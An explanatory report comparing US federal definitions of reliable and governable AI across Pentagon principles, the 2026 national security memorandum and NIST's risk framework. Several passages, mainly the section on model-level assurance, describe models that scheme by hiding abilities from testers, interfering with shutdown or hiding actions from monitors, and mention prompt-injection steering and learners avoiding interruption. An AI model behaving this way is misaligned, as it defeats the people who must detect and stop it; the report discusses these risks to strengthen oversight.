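# Reliability and governability as requirements for AI models in US federal assurance

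## What AI assurance is and who sets the requirements

AI assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements in its intended use. Two requirements are central to US defense and intelligence policy on AI. Reliability means that a system dependably does what its owners intended within a use they have defined. Governability means that a system stays under human control, with people able to detect unintended behavior and then stop or correct the system. The Secretary of Defense adopted both in February 2020 as part of the department's AI Ethical Principles, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Both have remained in policy through two changes of administration, though not always under the same names.

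### Claims, arguments and evidence

AI assurance requires arguments and evidence that justify confidence in a system, not just a commander's trust in a tool that has impressed her for a week. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) summarized this in its slides *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". In a later set, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the office listed those who need that confidence, including commanders, program managers, regulators, taxpayers and allied countries.

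*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the CDAO, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, gives the fullest definition of assurance. It defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, operating within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide what counts as "sufficient" and "unacceptable". The developer begins with an assurance claim, a statement that the people who depend on the system must be able to believe. The developer then builds an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the claim is true. The system counts as assured once those people accept the case.

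An intelligence agency might want a tool that summarizes long reports for its analysts. One claim might be that the summaries almost never include information that isn't in the original report. The evidence could be several hundred summaries that experienced analysts have checked line by line against the originals. The claim would also need an argument for why those reports resemble the ones the tool will process in daily work. Another claim might be that an administrator can take the tool out of service within minutes, with the record of a drill as evidence.

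MITRE's definition differs slightly. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes assurance as a process for finding, assessing and managing risk, and traces the term to software assurance and quality assurance. Whether assurance means the process or the grounds for confidence it yields matters little. Inconsistent definitions of the related terms cause more trouble. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports and found that definitions often conflicted or were missing. In their own synthesis, "governable" covers matters such as legal compliance, oversight and liability, but has no separate entry for stopping a system. A supplier could therefore truthfully call a product governable in that sense without offering what the Pentagon means by the word.

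### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Programmers of conventional software write rules to meet a specification. Testers compare the program's behavior with the specification, and engineers can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code. Some AI also follows human-written rules. In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Department of Defense calls this kind of AI "just software" and sees no need for new test methods.

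Machine learning removes much of what the tester relied on. Developers give a model many examples and corrective feedback, from which it develops its own procedure, stored as numerical parameters. A large language model may have billions of these parameters, and they generally have no clear meaning in terms of the task. Nobody can tell from the code that runs the model what the summary tool will do with a report it has never processed, because much the same code could run a good model or a bad one.

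There is also no full specification to check a model against. The agency can set and test some conditions for a good summary, such as keeping the source's caveats and inventing no names, but it cannot write down the right summary of every report that might arrive. General-purpose models are even harder to specify fully, because people use them for tasks for which nobody explicitly trained them. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks a model is unreliable for, as well as how well it performs the task in the contract.

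The remaining option is to run the model on many inputs and generalize from the results. Engineers test aircraft and artillery this way. It works because behavior between two tested points is mostly smooth, and engineers can use physics to predict where it isn't, such as at speeds near Mach 1. For most machine learning, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where such regions lie. A tiny change in input can change the output sharply, and the bad regions may be scattered throughout the range of use instead of lying at its edges. Standard test designs interpolate between tested points, so they tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is.

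Nobody tests a large conventional program exhaustively, so Kapusta and colleagues draw the contrast too sharply when they write that a model, unlike deterministic software, cannot undergo exhaustive testing. The difference is that testers of a conventional program can also rely on its specification and readable logic, and a trained model gives them far less of either. Assurance of a model therefore has to depend more on test results, even though those results generalize less well than they do for conventional software.

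Assurance also goes out of date. Developers retrain models, and inputs change as the world does. These changes can cause drift, a change in performance after deployment. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make assurance conditional on monitoring and reassessing the system for as long as it is in service.

### The model and the system

An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained network, together with its tools, data, interface, safeguards and operators. In the summary tool, other software fetches the report, cuts it into pieces the language model can handle, adds an instruction and displays the result, perhaps with links to the source. The system also includes access rules, logs, an off switch and an analyst, who may or may not open the original report.

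Faults can arise in the model or in the rest of the system. If the model turns "an unconfirmed report of a missile test" into "a missile test", the model is at fault, though a system that shows the source sentence beside the summary may let the analyst catch the error. If the fetching software drops the last twenty pages of a long report without warning, the analyst can get a misleading summary even if the model perfectly summarizes the text it received. Testing the model alone would not reveal that fault. Testing the system once is not enough either, because if the vendor later replaces the model, the earlier results are weak evidence of how the system will perform.

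Agencies already run tools of this kind at scale. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* describes two platforms. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon uses for work such as research and drafting documents, had passed 1.5 million active users by June 2026. The General Services Administration's USAi offers document summaries to civilian agencies. A single model may underlie many such tools and meet the requirements in only some of them.

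When separate teams review security and safety, they can miss faults that involve both. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a robot whose security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts meet their reliability figures. Both teams approve the robot, but neither has checked whether someone could tamper with the sensor input so that the model steers the robot into a dangerous maneuver.

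### What a requirement demands, and of whom

Reliability and governability are regulatory targets, meaning properties that officials name in a rule and that someone must then demonstrate. A speed limit is a simple example because it comes with a number and an instrument for measuring speed. For the summary tool, somebody still has to decide what counts as an error and how many errors are too many. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave those decisions open. Their process requires developers to set criteria for accepting a system, but it fixes no level of performance or risk. This lets the same process apply to both a supply forecast and an autonomous vehicle, but it also means that two programs can each declare a system reliable on very unequal evidence.

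Agencies have the first duty to demonstrate that AI models meet the requirements. The main current instrument for national security is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump made assurance one of four pillars of policy. He addressed it to fifteen executive branch officials, and it creates no rights that outsiders could enforce in court. Companies do not need permission under it to train a model or sell one to the public.

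The requirements affect developers mostly when they sell to the government. Agencies can write them into contracts, and the president told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Under the memorandum, a developer that sells nothing to these agencies, directly or through another supplier, does not have to give them evidence. But the memorandum also encourages agencies to adapt open-source models, and an agency that downloads one may have no contract with its developer. In that case, the agency must produce the evidence itself or pay someone else to do so.

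### The agencies involved

Within the Department of Defense, the CDAO is primarily responsible for developing and deploying AI. It issues guidance, which the armed services and defense agencies carry out in their own programs. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when, according to GAO, the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

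The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets common standards for them. In October 2026, its director, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The official responsible for the intelligence agencies' AI standards therefore also helps lead AI policy for the whole government.

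The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, supplies methods for AI assurance. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists research, testing and evaluation, and writing guidelines and standards among NIST's tasks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models. NIST's AI guidance is voluntary unless another authority makes it binding.

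The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, has that kind of authority. It instructs agencies on how to govern their use of AI, notably in memorandum M-25-21, which covers systems outside national security. For national security systems, the president has told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a separate policy, as consistent with the civilian rules as is appropriate.

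GAO examines whether agencies meet requirements and recommends changes, but it does not set the requirements. Its leverage comes from Congress. In one review, GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and advised each agency to systematically collect lessons from its acquisitions, and all four agreed. But an agency may agree to a recommendation and not carry it out. In its October 2026 report on the Pentagon, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations.

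The names of some of these bodies and documents are changing. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) that the Pentagon announced a matching new name for the CDAO on November 13. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used the old term in December. The memorandum of June 2026 takes its definition of AI from a statute, which an executive order cannot amend.

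### The assurance tasks in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House gave two of these bodies specific assurance work in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 (full text in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The Department of Defense, working with NIST and ODNI, was to keep refining its frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for Responsible AI and generative AI. ODNI, in consultation with the department and CAISI, was to publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies under Intelligence Community Directive 505, their directive on AI.

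"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its way of putting the 2020 ethical principles into practice. The program kept a place in the Trump administration's AI plan even though the president had annulled many of his predecessor's AI directives within weeks of taking office, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* observed. Its content has since changed. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 strategy ties Responsible AI to models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

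The plan also gives a reason for caution. It says that technologists understand broadly how large language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". According to the plan, this makes a particular system's behavior hard to predict, which in turn makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. Elsewhere, the plan still calls for aggressive adoption rather than asking the military to wait, and it proposes research to improve understanding of these systems through a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

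This argument and the two assurance tasks appear in different parts of the plan. The tasks are under a heading on secure design, alongside warnings about poisoned data and other malicious inputs. But a model that nobody fully understands can fail without an adversary when an ordinary report differs from its training examples, and a standard that covers only tampering would miss that failure.

Both tasks were also recommendations. The plan is not an executive order, and Breaking Defense counted about 19 actions in it that named the Department of Defense, none of which were commands. In his June 2026 memorandum, however, the president directed the national security agencies to assure the AI they adopt.

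## What reliability and governability mean in the official texts

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires reliable AI but does not use the word "governable". The Pentagon's pairing of the two words dates to October 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board was a panel of technology executives and academics that advised the Secretary of Defense. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the Board's assignment to a protest at Google, where some 4,000 employees petitioned against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. The department needed Silicon Valley's talent and feared more such resistance.

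### How the wording changed between 2019 and 2020

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a supporting document from 2019, explains the board's proposed wording at length. The Department of Defense revised that wording before adopting it in February 2020, and the final text appears in the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Part of the definition | Proposed in October 2019 | Adopted in February 2020 |
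|---|---|---|
| Reliable: the use | "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Reliable: what to test | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Reliable: the duty to test | "should be tested and assured" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" |
| Governable: what to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
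| Governable: how to stop a system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
| Governable: when to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Both versions call for testing throughout the system's life cycle. The change from "should" to "will" turned advice into a commitment by the department. In its announcement, the department did not explain the other changes, so any account of their effects has to rely on the wording alone.

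A domain of use is a range of conditions that an input can fall outside, whereas a use can be just a task. If someone gives an approved summary tool a report in a language that the testers never tried, the tool is still performing its approved use, but the test results are weak evidence of how well it does so. An agency can fix this by specifying languages, formats and lengths in the approved use. The Defense Innovation Board cared about the boundary because, in risky and less mature applications, it wanted a system to detect that it had left its domain and then either ask a human operator for guidance or halt.

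Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" added a word for doing the job well, which the 2019 wording lacked. A system can be safe, secure and robust while doing its job badly under all conditions. But the change also removed the word that covered messy inputs, and a system can be effective on clean inputs yet fail on messy ones. The Board wanted testers to make sure that anomalous inputs would not drastically change a system's behavior. Under the 2020 wording, testers have to try the summary tool on a badly scanned page only if the agency counted bad scans as part of the use.

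"Unintended consequences" is broader than "unintended harm or disruption", but by less than it seems, because the Board had already explained in a footnote that "harm" could include damage to the department's communications or its ability to make decisions. The new phrase also has no threshold. Every system has some unintended consequences, many of them trivial and a few welcome, so no system could meet the clause if read literally. An agency that wants to apply it has to list the consequences that matter, and so ends up writing something like "harm or disruption" in its own words.

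### Who or what may stop a system

The clause on stopping a system changed twice. GovCIO Media's article *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* reproduces a draft in which AI systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The draft does not specify who or what would do this.

At the Board's public meeting on October 31, 2019, the computer theorist Danny Hillis objected that AI systems can behave in ways their designers find very hard to predict, and he asked for an explicit principle that a human must be able to deactivate every AI system in the department (Defense Daily, 2019). Eric Schmidt, the Board's chairman and a former chief executive of Google, proposed wording that would let either a human or an automatic system do so. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the discussion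 centered on the "off switch question" before the principles passed with all in favor. Michael McQuade, who had led the work, told reporters afterward that the general principle was probably more relevant than whether a machine or a person did the deactivating.

There are good reasons to allow automatic shutdown. An operator cannot switch off a system that has lost contact with its base, and Klare reports that the Arms Control Association had asked the Board for automatic deactivation in that case. The Board also noted that people cannot supervise every interaction of a fast system, and it cited the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices hit a set limit. These reasons do not conflict with Hillis's demand, because a system can have both an automatic cutoff and a switch for a person.

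The Defense Innovation Board gave a different reason for stopping short of requiring that people be able to disable every AI system completely. The military already uses some systems without AI that it cannot turn off or recall after a certain point, so a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". In the same footnote, the Board conceded that worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable". The comparison with existing weapons is weaker than it looks, because gunners can calculate where an artillery shell will land even though they cannot recall it. The Board itself said that AI systems may "fail in surprising ways", and operators need a way to stop a system more when they cannot predict its behavior.

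When the department adopted the principles, it dropped the words "human or automated", which brought the wording close to the earlier draft. On a strict reading, this changed little. An automatic cutoff alone could arguably satisfy "human or automated" too, so Hillis never got his guarantee. The 2020 sentence is also ambiguous. It says the department "will design and engineer AI capabilities" to do their job "while possessing the ability" to detect problems and stop systems, and the grammar leaves open whether the department or the AI possesses that ability. Trained staff and a tested procedure may be enough if it is the department, but engineers have to build the means into the product if it is the AI.

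Later texts name people more clearly, but each has a narrower scope. For weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last reissued in 2023, requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. President Trump ordered an update of that directive by early September 2026, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes that, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told a new steering committee to assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". This provision puts no requirement on any particular system.

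### What an agency would have to show

The 2020 definition of "reliable" gives an auditor three things to look for. The first is a written description of the intended use, specific enough that two people would agree on whether a given input falls under it. The second is a set of criteria for safety, security and effectiveness, each of which needs separate evidence because a tool can summarize documents well and still leak them. The third is test results that cover the version now in service, since the commitment covers the system's whole life cycle.

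The Defense Innovation Board thought that defining the domain of use could be "incredibly difficult" for systems that keep learning after deployment. Test criteria can be just as hard to define, because a tool that predicts future events may produce outputs that testers cannot yet compare with a known right answer. The Board recommended that the Pentagon's research office develop benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with human performance. It also wanted the amount of assurance to depend on the stakes, and thought that perhaps "less or even no assurance" was necessary where no one's life, well-being or property was at risk. The department's principle itself includes neither such a scale nor a minimum level of performance. It commits the department to testing and assuring its AI, and only the word "assurance" implies that the AI has to perform well.

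"Governable" calls for evidence of detection, avoidance and disengagement or deactivation. Testers can measure detection by planting faults and recording how many the operators or monitoring software detect, and how quickly. They can measure disengagement by timing a drill. Avoidance is harder to measure because testers must show that something did not happen and that the safeguards were the reason. The three also depend on one another. For example, the commitment to disengage covers systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but operators won't know when to disengage a system unless they or their monitoring software detect that behavior.

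Stopping a system can also cause problems. If operators repeatedly interrupt a system that learns by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), it may learn the wrong lesson, such as avoiding a useful action that usually comes before an interruption. The Board called safe interruption of a continually learning system "no easy task", though it cited research in which such systems learned to perform well despite interruptions. For complex systems, it recommended designs that isolate a failing part or let the whole system fail gracefully. A drill should therefore record what happens after the stop as well as how long the stop takes.

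### The four words of the 2026 memorandum

In the assurance pillar of NSPM-11, the White House directs the national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each of these four words. It does not contain the word "governable" or the verbs "disengage" and "deactivate".

The 2026 definition of reliability is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The "given conditions" correspond to the defined uses in the 2020 principle. That principle is largely a promise to specify and test, while the 2026 definition describes the performance itself. If "without failure" is taken literally, no large language model meets the standard on open-ended work.

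The memorandum brings back robustness, the word the department removed in 2020, in a stronger form. The Board had asked for robustness only within the domain of use. Under the memorandum, a robust system maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This requirement makes sense in war, where conditions rarely match the test plan, but it is hard to test because no one can list every unintended condition. The phrase "a level" leaves room for a lower standard in such cases. A summary tool might count as robust if it produced a partial summary with a warning when given a report in an unfamiliar language.

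Steerability, the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives, has no counterpart in the 2020 pair. The memorandum does not define "internal behavior", so for a language model this could cover further training or perhaps just written instructions. It also does not specify who may set the objectives. An attacker who hides instructions in a document and gets the model to follow them has also steered it, so an agency that buys steerability needs to limit who can steer the model.

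Controllability comes closest to governability. It is the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring corresponds to detection. Corrective action is broader than disengagement, since it could mean stopping the system, restoring an earlier version or removing a permission, and an operator may prefer either of the last two to losing the tool altogether. But the definition sets no time limit, so an agency that could repair a misbehaving tool only overnight might still call it controllable.

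*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* assesses the memorandum in separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the standard "precise" and takes it to mean, in practice, that a system is "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would be a good rule, but it is stronger than the definition of controllability. Nguyen also reads "steerable" as steerable to the commander's intent, which is a natural reading but also adds to the text.

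The memorandum also does not clearly require the same evidence for every property. Its sentence on testing and evaluation lists reliability among the properties to assure, along with confidentiality, integrity, availability and interoperability. It omits robustness, steerability and controllability, although agencies must prioritize research on technologies that enable these three properties and reliability. An official could therefore argue that the memorandum requires tests of reliability but only suitable design for controllability. Much depends on the standardized test methods that defense and intelligence officials had to submit for White House review by early October 2026.

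President Trump's memorandum rescinded his predecessor's National Security Memorandum 25 and directed the Secretary of War to bring all relevant policies into line with it, but did not repeal the 2020 principles. The Pentagon now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection on its website, with a warning that some of the information may be outdated, but this does not cancel the policy. For now, a program office has two sets of terms to work with. It would be safest to explicitly require the ability to stop the system, because an ability to take "corrective action" does not guarantee it.

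### From the system to the model

All four definitions in the memorandum concern systems, and the 2020 principles concern "capabilities" and "deployed systems". In October 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) instead restated the principles of reliability and governability as properties of a model. Pistillo and Stix wrote it for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They call a model reliable if it tends to behave as its developers or deployers intend, and governable if its developers or deployers can control it to prevent or limit unintended consequences, if necessary by disengaging it.

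Pistillo and Stix took part of their wording for "reliable" from the Pentagon's February 2025 test guidebook, which had used it to describe a "trustworthy" model. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, summarize the guidebook as saying that such a model, "when employed correctly", will dependably do well what its designers built it to do and "dependably not do undesirable things".

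Unlike the 2020 text, their restatement covers a model's propensities, which can follow it from one use to the next. A model that tends to conceal its mistakes may do so in a summary tool this year and in a planning tool next year, and separate tests of each tool could miss the pattern. The 2020 principle of governability treats stopping a system as an engineering problem in which the AI is passive. Pistillo and Stix consider a model that works against the controls on it, for example by hiding an ability during testing or interfering with a shutdown. They call secretly pursuing unintended goals "scheming" and propose tests for it.

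They know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model's propensity to behave as intended, and they cite NIST's remark that experts lack consensus on how to measure trustworthiness. Testers can instead look for evidence against the model, as in a "background check". A clean result then shows only that they found no problem, which is weaker than the affirmative case that assurance normally requires.

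The model-level definition of reliability also lacks a defined use, because a general-purpose model has no single one. A failure rate depends on the set of tasks over which it is measured. Suppose a model misstates a fact in 1 percent of its summaries of maintenance reports and in 20 percent of its summaries of intercepted calls. Its overall error rate is 2.9 percent in an office where nine-tenths of the summaries are of maintenance reports and the rest are of intercepted calls, but 10.5 percent in an office that handles equal numbers of both. Neither figure can be called *the* reliability of the model. The guidebook's condition "when employed correctly" partly makes up for the lack of a defined use, since nobody can employ a model correctly without some idea of what it is for. The shorter definition that Pistillo and Stix go on to use omits that condition.

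It is also unclear whose intentions count. Pistillo and Stix write "developers and/or deployers" and note that the two may disagree. A developer might train its model to protect privacy and refuse to help with severe harm, while an agency wants it for intelligence gathering or offensive cyber operations. If the model refuses, it behaves as its developer intended but not as the agency wants. A written statement of the intended use would establish what the agency expects, though it would not make the model comply. Pistillo and Stix do take the use into account for decisions, recommending that acceptable failure rates depend on how sensitive the application is. It would be sensible to test the model for bad propensities regardless of where it may be used, and to claim reliability only for a particular use.

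Governability applies less well to a model on its own. A model can help by not resisting correction, which researchers call corrigibility. Pistillo and Stix explicitly distinguish this from control, which comes from measures placed around the model, such as monitoring and human approval of important actions. Yet control measures are a large part of what they would test as model governability. Apollo Research uses a narrower definition in the one-page version of the memorandum, where governability means only that people can disengage or deactivate a misbehaving model. Even that depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model, because a model that is easy to stop in one tool could be impossible to stop in another that lacks a good off switch.

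### How the two properties come apart

A system can be reliable without being governable, or governable without being reliable. For example, two AI agents might each place 500 orders a day for spare parts at an air base. The first gets one order in 10,000 wrong, or about one every twenty days, but its orders go straight to suppliers and shutting it down takes two days. The second gets one order in twenty wrong, or 25 a day, but each order waits an hour in a queue, where a clerk can cancel it or halt the agent with one command.

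On an ordinary day the first agent is far better, and the base's staff would reasonably find the second one exhausting. Then a supplier renumbers its parts, and both agents start getting every order wrong. If the clerk notices within the hour, she halts the second agent before any bad orders leave the queue. The first agent sends out 1,000 bad orders even if someone notices immediately. Its excellent record was accurate, but only for the old part numbers. Evidence of reliability applies to the conditions of the test, and the ability to stop a system matters most when those conditions change.

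The official definitions separate the two properties less cleanly. The 2020 principle of governability begins with a commitment to design AI that fulfills its intended functions, so a strict reader could say that the second agent fails both requirements. The means of stopping a system must also be reliable. If the halt command works only nine times in ten, the second agent is less governable than one would expect from its manual. An agency could also write a maximum shutdown time into its safety criteria, and the first agent would then fail the reliability requirement too.

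Pistillo and Stix compare control measures to a second parachute, for use when the tests for scheming have missed something. A backup is most valuable when it fails independently of the first protection. For the two ordering agents, the failures are probably independent, since renumbering parts does not affect the halt command. But a model that hid its abilities from testers might also hide its actions from the people monitoring it, so a single cause could defeat both protections.

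## How the two requirements fit into federal risk management frameworks

The 2020 principles and the 2026 memorandum don't specify how reliable a system has to be or how quickly people must be able to stop it. Agencies usually settle such questions through risk management. They estimate what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and then decide how to respond. The main American guide to doing this for AI is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST wrote this voluntary framework at the direction of Congress for organizations of every kind, so it has no rules specific to defense.

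### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies, assigning responsibilities and building the habits that the other three functions rely on. Mapping means describing a system's purpose, users, setting and possible harms. Measuring means testing and monitoring the system for the risks identified during mapping. Managing means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to field the system. For the intelligence agency's summary tool, mapping would produce a written statement of which analysts will use it and on what reports, measuring would produce error rates, and managing would produce a decision to field the tool and a plan for withdrawing it.

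NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is validity and reliability, which NIST treats as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. The other six are safety, security (with resilience), accountability (with transparency), explainability (with interpretability), privacy and fairness. NIST warns that the characteristics often conflict, and it leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgment.

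Most of the definitions come from international standards. Validation confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions and "for a given time interval". A system can be reliable without being valid for a particular use. For example, a summary tool might work dependably on the news articles its developer tested it on but not be valid for intercepted calls.

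Robustness is a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance" in varied circumstances. NIST adds that a robust system should minimize harm to people in unexpected settings. A safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines reliability and robustness in almost the same words as NIST, but its definition of reliability has no time interval. Suppose a tool passes its acceptance test in March and has deteriorated by September. If the agency had set the interval at a year, the tool would fail NIST's definition, but under the memorandum the vendor could reply that it performed as required when the agency tested it. The memorandum also changes "its level" to "a level" in the definition of robustness, which loosens the standard for unfamiliar conditions.

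### Where NIST asks for evidence

Each function breaks down into numbered subcategories that describe outcomes. Under MEASURE 2.5, the main subcategory for reliability, an organization should demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable" before deploying it, and document how far the results generalize beyond the conditions of development.

MEASURE 2.6 links safety to risk tolerance, the risk an organization is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The organization has to show that the system's remaining risk stays within that tolerance and that it "can fail safely", particularly when someone pushes it beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST also wants the safety metrics to reflect response times for failures. The 2020 principles and the 2026 definitions don't mention response times.

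Under MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's framework, organizations should have working mechanisms, and people who understand their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". The Pentagon's principle of governability also covers disengaging and deactivating systems. NIST usefully adds superseding, which means handing a system's task to a person, an older program or another model so that the work can continue. NIST also judges misbehavior against the intended use, which the organization should have written down during mapping, while the Pentagon's principle refers to "unintended behavior". NIST's wording is easier to audit, but it can miss alarming behavior that the written use never ruled out.

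The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described version 1.0 as "being revised", and news coverage from September onward showed no revised draft. NIST plans to update the framework's companion playbook of suggested actions only after the revision, according to a notice in the playbook's *Govern* chapter.

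In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version of the framework tailored to critical infrastructure. In August, it published a draft method that organizations can use to design their own AI evaluations, with comments due by October 6 (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)).

MEASURE 2.5, MEASURE 2.6 and MANAGE 2.4 mention none of the topics that the White House wants removed, so NIST could make the recommended cuts without changing them. GOVERN 3.2 is at greater risk because NIST put it in a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It matters for governability because it calls for organizations to define who oversees an AI system and how people and the system divide the work. If NIST deleted the whole category, GOVERN 3.2 would go too, though MAP 3.5 would still call for documented processes for human oversight.

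### The crosswalk from the Pentagon's words to NIST's

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared NIST's August 2022 draft of the framework with the Pentagon's five principles. She recommended that the Pentagon keep the terms "responsible" and "traceable" and take most of its other vocabulary from NIST. "Reliable" would become "reliability", and "governable" would become "safe".

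Her main complaint about "reliable" is that the Pentagon's definition combines safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to verify separately. Verifying security may require experts in cyberattacks, while verifying safety may involve checking what the system does when it loses communications. She also wants the word to cover consistency over time. Her example is software that correctly recognizes mobile missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time. If that rate falls to 98 percent, the software misses one carrier in fifty and might mistake it for a passenger bus.

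The point about bundling is sound. The point about time is weaker, because the 2020 principle already calls for testing across a system's whole life cycle. Consistency is also not enough, since software that recognized 60 percent of missile carriers every year would be consistent but of little use. NIST's definition covers this better than Probasco's explanation of it, because a reliable system must also "perform as required".

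Probasco relied on NIST's discussion of safety for "governable", because it mentions the ability to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended function. She concluded that the department could drop "governable", since "safe" would cover stopping a system and "accuracy" would cover its performance. NIST's final text added human intervention to the passage on shutdown, which brought it a little closer to the Pentagon's principle.

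NIST's term "safe" is a poor substitute for governability. NIST's definition covers danger to life, health, property and the environment, while governability covers unintended consequences of any kind. An AI agent that starts sending draft assessments to the wrong office may endanger none of those four things, but someone still needs to be able to stop it. The definition also applies only "under defined conditions", and people most need to be able to shut a system off in conditions that nobody defined in advance.

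NIST lists shutdown among the practical approaches to safety, along with simulation and testing, rather than in its definition of safety. A developer could therefore make a good case that a system is safe without giving anyone a way to stop it.

The word "safe" fits weapons worst. A weapon that works as intended endangers life and property, so the Pentagon could call it safe in NIST's sense only by carefully choosing the "defined conditions". Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If a ship's missile defense starts behaving oddly during an attack, the captain has to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the danger of turning it off. She has that choice only if the system is governable, and she cannot describe the choice clearly if "safe" means both reliable and governable.

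Probasco compared the Pentagon's principles with NIST's characteristics. NIST's subcategories match the principles better than the characteristics do, because governability depends on what an organization can do as well as on the system's qualities.

| Part of the 2020 principles | Closest NIST subcategory | What NIST's text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Defined uses | MAP 3.3: specify and document the scope of application | How narrow the scope has to be |
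| Testing for effectiveness | MEASURE 2.5: demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable | The minimum level of performance |
| Testing for safety and security | MEASURE 2.6 and 2.7 | The risk tolerance |
| Detecting unintended consequences | MEASURE 2.4 and 3.1: monitor the system in production and track unanticipated risks | How quickly monitoring must detect a problem |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | MEASURE 2.6: fail safely | Harm to things other than safety |
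| Disengaging or deactivating | MANAGE 2.4 | How long a shutdown may take |

### One vocabulary or two

The best argument for a shared vocabulary is that the Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies that also sell to civilian agencies and private customers. If every buyer means the same thing by "robust", a developer can run one set of tests and write one set of documents for all of them. CSET adds that single-purpose terms help engineers negotiate trade-offs, and that the United States would be more persuasive in international talks if its agencies used the same words.

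Organizations that use the same terms may still measure risk differently. NIST warns that the developer's risk metrics may not match those of the organization that deploys the system, and that the developer may not disclose its own.

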